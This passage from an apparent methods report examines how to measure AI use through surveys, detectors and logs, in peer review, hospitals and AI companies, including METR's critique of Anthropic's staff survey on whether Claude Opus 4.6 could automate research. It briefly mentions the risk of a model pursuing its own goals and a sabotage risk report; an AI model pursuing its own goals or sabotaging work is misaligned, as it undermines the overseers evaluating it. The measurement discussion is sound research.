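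Surveys that combine scribes with private chatbots can therefore show a large rise in AI use even if hidden use has not grown. In the British surveys, Heidi Health accounts for much of the growth, although doctors had to write its name in under "other" in 2025 and some may not have done so. ChatGPT use also doubled, as did the use of AI for diagnosis. Even these categories don't separate approved from private use, because some practices may allow ChatGPT and some doctors may have signed up for a scribe on their own. Blease and colleagues found that, among doctors who used AI, 47% of locums (doctors who fill in temporarily at different practices) used it for diagnosis, compared with 21% of partners. Practices may know less about how locums work than about how their permanent staff do.

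### Surveys on unapproved tools

Whether a tool is "unapproved" depends on whose approval counts. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, note that European law requires AI tools for clinical purposes to pass an assessment, and that ChatGPT has not passed one. By that standard, a Swedish doctor who asks ChatGPT about a patient is using an unauthorized tool even if her hospital doesn't object. They analyzed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish doctors in the winter of 2023–24. Doctors described using such tools for paperwork and, as they would a colleague, for second opinions, for instance on rare cases. The study is about the purposes of this use, not its prevalence.

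The most widely reported American figures come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells medical reference software. *Survey finds use of unauthorized ‘shadow AI’ tools running rampant* (Paone, 2026) reports that 40% of the 518 health care providers and administrators the company surveyed had come across an unauthorized AI tool at work. According to eMarketer, 17% admitted using one, and about one in ten said they had done so for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in the result, since its *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?* advertises the company's own AI product next to the findings.

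The gap between 40% and 17% could arise even if everyone reported their own use honestly. If 17% of staff use unapproved tools and each person knows the habits of just three colleagues, 43% will know at least one user, which is close to the reported 40%.

A survey by Black Book Market Research found a much higher rate, with 58% of front-line staff saying they had used general AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the previous month (Becker's Hospital Review, *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*). Only 136 front-line staff took part, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 66%. The difference from 17% is too large to be due to chance, but the surveys' different definitions can explain it, because a hospital may well have approved Copilot.

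Many clinicians may not know which tools their employer has approved. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* found that only 51% of respondents who were aware of their organization's AI policies knew of one that listed approved and unapproved tools. Researchers would do better to ask clinicians which tools they used and who supplied them, then compare the answers with the hospital's list.

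### Clinical notes and patient messages

There appears to be no published estimate of how much text in real patient records comes from private chatbots. The nearest evidence is again self-reported. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, 44% said they used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for discharge summaries and referral letters. They said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% had come across an error that mattered clinically.

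A classifier can detect AI-written medical reports under test conditions. In *The detectability paradox*, a classifier distinguished AI-written reports from human ones with 98% accuracy, while clinical experts were right 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers generated the AI reports themselves, so the classifier's accuracy could be much lower on real notes from unknown chatbots.

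Copied text also complicates estimates based on real records. The AMA reports on a study in which about half the words in clinical notes were copied from earlier notes. One AI-written paragraph can therefore appear in many notes whose authors never used AI.

Suppose an approved scribe drafts 2,100 of a hospital's 10,000 notes and private chatbots draft 300. A perfect detector would flag all 2,400. The hospital can use the scribe's records to exclude those 2,100 notes and test only the rest. But if staff have copied paragraphs from the scribe's drafts into 400 other notes, the detector will flag 700 notes instead of 300, making private use look more than twice as common as it is.

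Most research on AI use in messages to patients concerns approved tools. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymized messages. When hospitals tried the drafts in practice, clinicians used few of them and nearly always edited the ones they used. Some clinicians may prefer a chatbot on their own phone, so low use of the official drafts doesn't mean that clinicians write their replies without AI. Messages are also short, which makes AI detectors less reliable.

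### A study for a hospital group

A hospital group could get further by combining a crosswise survey with records from its computer network. Suppose it employs 10,000 clinicians, and last month 3,000 of them used an AI tool that the hospital did not supply to help with a patient's care. The approved scribe doesn't count, because the hospital already knows who uses it. The survey asks two sensitive questions, each paired with a harmless one about a parent's birthday:

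> 1. In the last month, did you use any AI tool that the hospital did not supply to help with a patient's care, on any device?
> 2. In the last month, did you open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a hospital computer or over the hospital's wifi, for any purpose?

For each pair of questions, clinicians say only whether their two answers are the same or different. An outside body counts how many staff accounts connected to those three sites over the hospital's network and gives the hospital only the total. Network logs generally record which site someone visited but not what they typed. The table shows the result each source would produce if everyone answered the survey as truthfully as they could.

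| Clinicians | Number | Network logs | Answer to question 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot for patient care over the hospital's network | 1,200 | Counted | Yes |
| Used a chatbot for patient care only on a phone with mobile data | 1,500 | Missed | Yes |
| Used only AI that they did not recognize as AI, such as a summary above search results | 300 | Missed | No |
| Opened a chatbot over the hospital's network, but not for patient care | 500 | Counted | No |
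| Total counted | | 1,700 (17%) | 2,700 (27%) |

The logs miss 1,800 of the 3,000 users and include 500 people who didn't use AI for patient care. The survey misses only the 300 who don't know they used AI. Listing examples in the question, such as search summaries and AI features in reference apps, would help some of them answer correctly.

Question 2 makes it possible to check the survey against the logs. It asks about exactly what the logs record, so its true prevalence is known and it can serve as an anchor question. If k is the share in the logs and e the crosswise estimate for question 2, the share of people who answer at random is

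r = (e − k)/(1/2 − k).

If the logs show 17% and the survey gives 20.3%, r is 10%. The same random answering would raise the result for question 1 from 27% to 29.3%. Correcting for it brings the estimate back to 27%, with a standard error of about 2 points if 4,000 clinicians take part. The uncorrected 29.3% is closer to the true 30% only because random answers roughly offset the AI use that people didn't recognize.

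If question 2 gave less than 17%, random answers could not explain the shortfall, because they raise low figures. Some clinicians might have forgotten or denied their use, or AI users might have been less willing to take the survey. These errors could also offset random answers and make the survey match the logs by chance. A third question, about an AI tool that does not exist, would measure random answering separately. The logs need checking too, since they will undercount wherever several nurses share a login.

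The hospital should promise not to use the logs to discipline anyone, and keep that promise. Otherwise clinicians will switch to their phones. If half of the 1,200 who used a chatbot for patient care over the hospital's network switched, the number in the logs would fall from 1,700 to 1,100. The hospital might then announce that private AI use had dropped by a third, even though it hadn't changed.

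## Choosing and combining the methods

A journal that surveys its reviewers and also runs a detector on their reviews will get two different numbers. To choose or combine methods, researchers need to know what each one counts and how it tends to go wrong. The standard errors in the first four rows of the table are for the 1,000 invented reviewers, 300 of whom used AI.

| Method | What it counts | Protection for the respondent | Standard error | Main bias | Cost | What it misses |
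|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | People | Only a promise of confidentiality | 1.3 points | Users deny their use | Lowest | Use that people hide, forget or don't recognize |
| Forced response | People | A "yes" may come from the die | 2.3 points | People refuse to give a forced "yes" | Long instructions and a practice question | Use that people forget or don't recognize |
| Crosswise design | People | Neither answer is an admission | 3.1 points | Random answers push the estimate towards 50% | An extra anchor question | Use that people forget or don't recognize |
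| List experiment | People | Respondents give only a count | 6.6 points | Random answers, or a sensitive statement that changes the other counts | A very large sample and pilot surveys | Use that people forget or don't recognize |
| Word frequencies | Text or documents | Results describe groups only | Often under 1 point | Outdated reference text | Access to the text and regular updates | Help that left no trace in the wording |
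| Detector | Documents | None, because it labels individual documents | Often under 1 point | Error rates measured on the wrong kind of text | Fees and local testing | Help that left no trace, and disguised AI text |
| Usage logs | Accounts | Depends on who sees the logs | None if the logs cover everyone | Visits unrelated to the work | Cooperation from an employer or AI company | Private phones and other tools |

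### Bias against precision

The overall error used in earlier sections, which combines bias and chance in one number, is called root-mean-square error. It is the square root of the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, and it equals

√(bias² + standard error²).

The direct question's estimate is 10 points too low, which gives it the error of 10.1 points reported earlier. If everyone follows the instructions, the other three surveys have no bias, so their errors equal their standard errors, and all three are more accurate than the direct question.

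That remains true when some reviewers don't follow the instructions. If 10% say no whatever the die shows, forced response's error rises to 5.9 points. If 10% answer at random, the error is 3.7 points for the crosswise design and 7.3 for the list experiment. But forced response is worse than asking directly if the 100 users who deny their use also ignore the die, as in the earlier example.

The list experiment has the smallest advantage over a direct question. A direct question would be more accurate than even an unbiased list experiment if fewer than about 65 of the 300 users denied their use, which is a bias of under 6.5 points. To match the precision of forced response with 1,000 people, a list experiment needs about 8,500 people (1,000 × (6.65/2.29)²).

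A direct question may be the best way to track change, even when it is badly biased. Suppose AI use rises from 30% to 45% in a year, and one user in three denies it both times. Direct surveys would show a rise from 20% to 30%, which is 5 points too small but correctly shows that use grew by half. With 1,000 reviewers a year, the standard error of the change would be 1.9 points, compared with 9.4 for list experiments of the same size. But people may become more willing to admit AI use as it becomes normal, and direct surveys would then overstate the growth.

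### Tests against a known truth

These calculations assume a certain amount of lying and carelessness. To find out how people actually behave, researchers need a sensitive question with a known answer. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted no. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used the official result to test four survey methods. They surveyed by phone 2,655 people in 19 counties who, according to public records, had voted. In those counties, 65.3% of voters had voted no.

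| Method | Average bias across counties | Root-mean-square error | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 points | 24.2 points | 19% |
| List experiment | −14.9 points | 16.8 points | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +6.9 points | 11.8 points | under 1% |
| Randomized response | +4.0 points | 7.5 points | 13% |

In the endorsement experiment, people rated the state's governor, and a random half first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating in that half suggests opposition to the amendment. The method measures attitudes, so it isn't much use for counting people who used AI. The list experiment failed the test for design effects, which may explain part of its bias.

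Randomized response did best, but there are two reasons not to expect the same for AI use. The Mississippi respondents tossed a coin and said yes if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. First, the coin could only force a "yes," which was the respectable answer, so nobody had to make a false admission. Having to make one put people off in John and colleagues' experiments, and a forced "yes" to a question about AI use does look like an admission. Second, a survey of reviewers cannot copy the Mississippi design because it did not protect the people who needed protection. The coin never forced a "no," so anyone who said no revealed how they had voted.

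The accuracy may also be partly luck. Respondents first practiced on a question about whether they had voted. All of them had, so everyone should have said yes whatever the coin showed, but about 8% said no. If 8% had also said no to the main question regardless of the coin, the method would have turned a true "no" vote of 51% into an estimate of 63%, close to the official result. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no sign that counties with more mistakes in the practice round had higher estimates on the amendment, which counts against this explanation. Adjusting for people who had not really tossed a coin lowered their estimate to 54.9%, still much closer to the official result than the estimate from the direct question. They had also chosen counties where the "no" vote was surprisingly high, so the direct question may be more accurate elsewhere.

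A correct total can hide errors that cancel out. Höglinger and Jann avoided this problem in *More is not always better* by comparing people's answers with their behavior. They analyzed 6,152 American online workers who played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus and then answered a question about whether they had cheated. In the first game, players predicted a roll and reported whether they had been right. Nobody could check an individual's prediction, but the researchers could estimate from the odds that about 25% had cheated. In the second game, players had to roll a six. The researchers could see these rolls and found that 5% had cheated.

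In the prediction game, only 10% of cheaters confessed when asked directly. Forced response did no better, while the crosswise design got almost 30% to confess. But it also classified about 11% of honest players as cheaters. These false positives brought its overall estimate closer to the truth than any other method's, although it was still about 11 points too low. In the other game, few players cheated, the false-positive rate was 12%, and the crosswise estimate was about 8 points too high. Höglinger and Jann conclude that none of the indirect methods was better than asking directly. That is a little harsh on the crosswise design for someone who needs only a total, because its false-positive rate was nearly the same in both games, and an anchor question could have measured and removed most of the error from false positives.

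List experiments have a similar problem. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan surveyed people in New Zealand and London after the 2017 elections and checked official records to see whether each person had voted. When asked directly, 29% of nonvoters in New Zealand and 27% in London claimed to have voted, while almost no voters claimed the opposite. The list experiments didn't detectably reduce nonvoters' false claims, and they classified 7.5% and 7.9% of actual voters as nonvoters.

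The usual checks missed this. Both experiments passed the test for design effects and gave estimates of nonvoting closer to the official rate than the direct question did. Careless answering seems to be a large part of the cause. In London, the list experiment was much less accurate for people who answered quickly and couldn't remember the first or last statement on the list.

Kuhn and Vivyan give a rule for deciding which method will misclassify fewer people. If p is the prevalence and d the share of users who deny their use, a direct question misclassifies a share pd of all respondents. If a share r answer the list at random, and the rest answer honestly, the list experiment misclassifies r/2. The list therefore makes fewer errors when

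pd > r/2.

The false positives in the two surveys imply that r, the share of people who answer at random, was between 7% and 14%. Only 9% of respondents were nonvoters, so between 39% and 78% of those nonvoters would have had to lie for the list experiment to be worth using. The list experiment suits the reviewers better, because pd is 10% and the list therefore makes fewer errors unless more than 20% of people answer at random. However, this rule ignores chance variation, which is a bigger problem for the list experiment with 1,000 reviewers.

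### How large misreporting usually is

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases, including some from unpublished studies. In 196 of them, the researchers expected people to hide something. On average, the direct estimates were only 3.5 points lower than the list estimates, according to the later *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The average gap was 8 points for vote selling and close to zero for racial and religious prejudice.

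The average is a poor guide to any one question. For a new topic that people might want to hide, Blair and colleagues predict that a direct estimate could be from 26 points too low to 19 points too high. The gaps of 13 and 14 points in the British and Vietnamese surveys of cheating with AI are larger than average but well within that range.

The gap between a list and a direct question measures lying only if the list's estimate is correct. Kuhn and Vivyan's lists gave estimates of nonvoting 5.6 points higher than the direct questions in both places, without making nonvoters noticeably more honest, so careless answers could account for an average gap of 3.5 points. The gap could also understate lying, because someone who hides the behavior in both formats adds nothing to it.

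Many of the list experiments were too small to be worth running. According to the errata, a typical list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments probably gave worse estimates than a direct question would have. The threshold for the reviewers is higher because the counts on their list vary more. With 2,000 people, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds about 20 points.

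Blair and colleagues also describe when to expect misreporting. The respondent must have someone in mind whose opinion or power matters, think this person could learn the answer, believe this person prefers a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence for not giving it. A reviewer whose journal bans AI may meet all four conditions. If the journal allows AI and she knows it, the third probably does not hold, and a direct question may be good enough. The same conditions can lead people to exaggerate when the preferred answer is "yes."

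### Combining survey estimates

One way to reduce the noise in a list experiment is to use it only for people who haven't admitted anything. In *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, researchers count everyone who says yes to a direct question as a user, then estimate hidden use among the rest from their list answers. Among the 1,000 reviewers, 200 say yes. The other 800 include 100 hidden users, so the list gives 12.5% for that group on average. The combined estimate is

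0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30.

Combining the list with a direct question lowers the standard error from 6.6 points to 5.9. In the original applications, the variance fell by 12% to 50%. The method assumes that nobody falsely claims to use AI. Asking the list question first is also safer, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found in a pretest that people refused indirect questions more often after a direct one.

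When two surveys use different people, the standard way to combine their estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared standard error. Suppose forced response gives 30% and a separate list experiment gives 36%, with 1,000 people in each. The list experiment gets about a tenth of the weight, and the combined estimate is 30.6% with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 6-point gap could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is 7 points.

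Weighting by precision is right only if none of the surveys is biased. Suppose we add a third survey, which asks directly and gives 20% when the true rate is 30%. It has the smallest standard error, so it gets about three quarters of the weight. The combined estimate falls to 22.7%, with a 95% interval from 20.6% to 24.8%. Adding the third survey has moved the estimate further from the true rate and narrowed the interval.

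A better approach is to estimate each method's likely bias and how uncertain that estimate is. Researchers subtract the expected bias from each result, add the squared uncertainty about the bias to the squared standard error, and use the total to set the weights. In the table, the assumptions for the direct question come from Blair and colleagues' results. Those for forced response allow for about 5% of people ignoring the die, and those for the list experiment allow for about 10% answering at random.

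| Method | Result | Expected bias | Uncertainty about the bias | Corrected result | Total uncertainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 20% | −3.5 points | 11 points | 23.5% | 11.1 points | 11% |
| Forced response | 30% | −3 points | 4 points | 33% | 4.6 points | 64% |
| List experiment | 36% | +2 points | 3 points | 34% | 7.3 points | 25% |

The combined estimate is now 32.2%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 39%. The interval is more than three times as wide as before, but it includes the true value. The direct survey has little influence on the estimate because nobody knows how far to trust it, and surveying another 10,000 people directly would hardly increase its weight.

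The expected biases are partly a matter of judgment, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results and report how much the estimate depends on them. For instance, if forced response had no expected bias, the estimate would be 30.3%. The calculation also treats the biases as unrelated. If the same frightened reviewers say no in every survey, all the estimates will be too low, and the true uncertainty will be larger than the table shows.

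### Reconciling people with documents

A survey of reviewers and an analysis of their reviews can't be averaged, because they measure different things. The link between them is

share of documents = share of people who use AI × share of their documents in which they use it,

provided that users and non-users write the same number of documents. For the invented reviewers, that is 30% × 1/2 = 15%. To compare a survey with a text estimate, researchers therefore need to ask how many pieces of work people used AI for, as well as whether they used it.

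Even without that question, each figure limits what the other can be. AI was used in 600 of the 4,000 reviews. If users had help with all four of their reviews, 150 of the 1,000 reviewers would be users. If each had help with only one, 600 would be. An accurate text estimate of 15% of reviews is therefore compatible with any survey result between 15% and 60% of reviewers. If a survey found 10%, either the survey or the text estimate would have to be wrong. Counting help that leaves no trace in the wording could only raise the number of users.

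The share of people who use AI can be far from the share of work done with it. Among the paid online workers whose ChatGPT histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, 68% had used it on at least one study, but only 1% of all submissions were assisted. By the formula, the average user had help with about 1.5% of submissions, but few people were close to that average. 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.4%. If reviewing is similar, a journal could have many occasional users and still get most of its AI-assisted reviews from a handful of people. A yes-or-no survey can't detect this pattern, but a journal can look for it by estimating the AI share separately for reviewers who write many reviews and those who write few.

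### The order of decisions

The design of a study should start from the decision it is meant to inform, which determines whether to count people, documents or text, over what period, and how precisely. For example, a journal might plan to add a disclosure box to its review form if more than 10% of reviewers use AI. If the true prevalence is 30%, a crosswise survey of only 300 reviewers would typically give an interval from 19% to 41%, which is enough to justify adding the box. To find out whether the box reduced hidden use by 5 percentage points, the journal would need thousands of reviewers or a different method.

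The next question is whether people have a reason to lie, and Blair and colleagues' four conditions help answer it. Where AI is allowed and nobody minds, a well-worded direct question is cheapest and probably most accurate. Where an admission could lose someone a job or a reputation, the crosswise design with an anchor question currently seems best, although nobody has tested it on professionals' AI use. Forced response is more precise, but it depends on people who haven't used AI agreeing to give an answer that suggests they have. A list experiment makes sense only with several thousand respondents. If the work produces text, a text estimate is worth adding because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

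Researchers should settle privacy and consent before collecting any data. The random element in a survey protects people less if they answer the same question repeatedly. In the example, a reviewer who says yes to a forced-response question has a 68% chance of being a user. If her behavior doesn't change and she says yes again next month with a new roll of the die, the chance rises to 91%, and after a third yes it is 98%. A monthly survey should therefore draw new people each time or avoid linking a person's answers across months. An employer also shouldn't ask about respondents' own birthdays as the harmless question, since the personnel office has them on file.

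Reviews and patient notes are confidential, and many text detectors run on an outside company's computers. The journal or hospital should check that it may send the documents to that company, or run the analysis on its own machines. It should also tell people that it will estimate overall AI use and will not pursue individuals.

The most valuable addition is a small group whose AI use is known. Suppose 200 of the reviewers agree to share their chatbot histories after they have answered the survey. The histories show that 60 of them used AI on a review last month, and 20 of those 60 had denied it. The denial rate is one third, so the journal can correct the 20% from its direct survey to 0.20/(1 − 1/3), or 30%. The standard error is 3.3 points, about the same as for a crosswise survey of 1,000. The group also supplies around 120 reviews written with AI in the ways reviewers really use it, so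 the journal can measure what share of them a detector catches.

The order matters, because people who know that someone will check their histories have less reason to lie in the survey. The consent form should still say plainly that researchers will compare the histories with the answers. Sehgal and colleagues' form for the submission records said only that the researchers might connect responses to "prior research records," without naming the ChatGPT histories workers had donated earlier. That wording may be acceptable for anonymous online workers, but it would be a poor model for an employer studying its own staff.

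Volunteers are unlikely to be typical. Of the 767 workers whom Sehgal and colleagues asked for their submission records, 425 provided them. These 425 used ChatGPT about as much as the rest, but all 767 had already agreed once to share their chats. People who are hiding their AI use will tend to stay out of such a group. If only one in six of the volunteers who use AI had denied it, the journal would correct its 20% to just 24%. Histories from one chatbot also miss any use of others, and 76% of the workers who shared their histories used another AI service regularly. The journal should therefore ask volunteers about every tool they use and treat the corrected figure as a probable minimum.

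## Measuring AI use inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies have little reason to hide that they use AI, because their employers build the tools, encourage everyone to use them and keep logs. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that its maker, Anthropic, added to its production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A survey asking Anthropic's engineers whether they had used AI last month would reveal little, because nearly all of them could openly say yes.

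A company's logs are not enough to determine how much of the judgment in a project people hand over to a model, or how valuable the model's help is. Outsiders know even less because they see only the evidence that the company publishes. These unknowns matter for AI research automation, in which AI does AI research and development tasks that people used to do. Anthropic, for example, has promised stronger safeguards once its models can do enough of that work.

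### Decisions that leave little trace

A researcher might ask a model which of ten experiments to run, then spend three days writing the code by hand. She would have done nearly all the work as measured by code, messages or hours, even though the model made the most important choice.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of AI research automation and its effects, ranging from test scores to the number of researchers a company employs. The table shows the three most directly about how staff work with AI, with the paper's ratings of each.

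| Measure | What the company would collect | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up each kind of task, and whether it could replace a new junior researcher | High | Low | Answers are subjective |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's part |
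| Time tracking | Hours spent coding, designing experiments, prompting AI and reviewing its output, as recorded by software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Software can't record mental effort or thinking away from the screen |

The survey about high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring judgment. It would cover choices such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Chan and colleagues suggest building it into the approval process, so that people answer as they sign off. But they warn that researchers could have "reputational incentives to understate AI involvement." A researcher known for choosing good experiments may not want to report that a model chose the last one, even though she might exaggerate how much AI speeds up her coding.

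The ratings are discouraging for outsiders because the general staff survey, which is the easiest measure for companies to run and publish, relies most on opinion, and the answers about decisions would reveal strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the more sensitive measures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

Time tracking is hard to interpret without other evidence. If a team's time spent reviewing AI output falls from ten hours a week to five, the output may have become more reliable, or people may have stopped reading it carefully. Another of the fourteen measures, which counts defects in AI-generated code and analysis by how much human review each piece received, would help distinguish the two. If defects rise as review time falls, careless review is the more likely explanation.

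Anthropic's records suggest that people may hand over more work to AI than they describe. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and compared 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code from that month and six months earlier. Interviewees consistently said they kept strategic thinking and design decisions for themselves. More than half of survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Yet the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code had risen from 1% to 10%, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input had doubled to about 21 on average.

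The transcripts don't contradict the interviews outright, because an engineer can ask for a design and then reject it, and some took "fully delegate" to mean doing no checking at all. Many also said the boundary kept shifting. To find out who decides, a researcher would have to follow particular designs from the first prompt to the finished code and see how often people changed what the model proposed.

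Anthropic tried something similar in 2026 with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic also interviewed the researchers behind the advances that had made Mythos Preview unusually capable, and concluded that those advances were made without significant help from AI.

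Both conclusions may be right, but those researchers had the incentive that Chan and colleagues describe. Anthropic also acknowledges that it focused on claims that AI had done a great deal, so it would have missed AI contributions for which people took the credit. It gave outside reviewers more detail about the research advances but said it could not publish that detail.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

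In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company's safety policy requires a written case, for any model with that ability, that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule the ability out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

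Anthropic asked 16 people whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the last five and concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, summarized the result as 0 of 16, although a later section gave the original split.

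METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and saw survey questions that the company had not published. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The questionnaire's most serious fault was its choice of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16. A company that wants to call a risk very low needs to know whether its staff think the chance is 40% or 1%, and these answers didn't distinguish the two.

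METR also thought that the survey's title, opening line and main table could all encourage answers that made the model look less capable. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," where ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards. The opening line told staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR did not object in principle to telling people the survey's purpose.

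Questioning only the five people with higher answers was another source of bias, even if Anthropic put no pressure on them, because it could correct mistaken high answers but not mistaken low ones. Suppose 4 of 16 people believe that replacement is likely and 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Three skeptics and three believers answer "likely," so the first count is 6. If the company talks only to those six, it corrects the three skeptics and reports 3. Talking to all 16 would also correct the believer who answered "unlikely" and give the true figure of 4. METR rated this a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

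One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

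The missing answer became known through private correspondence. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. Anthropic made no redactions and let the criticism appear, but outsiders could learn of the error only with its cooperation. Anthropic had also been fairly frank about the weakness of its case, describing its grounds for ruling out the ability as "more tenuous than for any previous model." It chose to publish a sabotage risk report as if Opus 4.6 might have crossed the threshold.

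The follow-up also made later results hard to compare. When Anthropic asked 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with them, but it didn't do so this time. The initial answers to the two surveys were similar, at 5 of 16 (31%) and 5 of 18 (28%). Comparing the earlier survey's result after follow-up, 0 of 16, with 5 of 18 makes opinion appear to have changed suddenly. The difference between the initial results has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so these surveys can't show whether opinion changed.

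### METR's repairs and its agreement

METR recommends adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)," or letting people write any percentage. It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of each person's access to the model and how long they had it. Beyond the survey, it suggests that Anthropic report trends in spending on AI research and in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing power a given level of performance requires.

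These repairs would make the survey a better record of what staff believe, but they wouldn't show whether those beliefs are correct. METR doubts that people can judge the limits of a model they have barely used, so someone who answers 1% may know no more than someone who answers 10%. Asking for percentages would still help, because Anthropic could later check whether events that its staff called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time.

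METR also objected that the question was too narrow. AI could greatly speed up research before it fully replaces any researcher, for example by running and analyzing all the experiments while people choose the direction. While that was happening, everyone a company asked could still honestly answer "no" to the replacement question.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mostly on other evidence. METR had run its own tests of the model, and by the time of the review the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. If METR had seen only the published report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

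That is a reasonable position, but months of public use can reassure people only about a model that is already public. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6, and nobody will have it for a model that a company uses only internally.

### What the clock showed in 2025

METR's doubts about staff surveys come from an experiment it ran between February and June 2025. It had 16 experienced open-source developers list real tasks from their own projects, then chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. According to METR, the developers overestimated AI's time savings by about 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

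The slowdown finding is now dated, since it concerns early-2025 tools and people working on code they already knew well. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured still matters. They had just done the tasks and had no obvious reason to lie, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers the results unreliable and says they probably understate the time saved, because the experiment lost part of its comparison group.

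An experiment like this needs people to do some of their work without AI, and many are no longer willing to. Some declined to take part. Among the developers who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers left tasks unfinished when METR randomly assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to them that way.

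An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. If she submits only the 70, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, but the average across all 100 is 25%.

Parallel work caused another problem, because a developer who sets an agent to work on one task and turns to a second while waiting can't easily say how long the first one took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, or a design in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit but make recruiting them even harder. Recruitment might be close to impossible at an AI company; The Next Web reports that one Anthropic engineer had not written a line of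 code in five months.

### Speed, output and value

Most other evidence on the benefit of AI comes from people's own estimates. The table puts the results on one scale as uplift, which is a person's speed or the value of their output with AI, divided by the same measure without it. An uplift below 1 means that AI made the person slower or their output less valuable.

| Source | People | Period | Uplift | Basis |
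|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first experiment | 16 | February–June 2025 | 0.84 | Measured time |
| METR, second experiment | 57 | From August 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22 | Measured time, probably too low |
| Anthropic, staff survey | 132 | August 2025 | 1.5 on average | Self-reported productivity |
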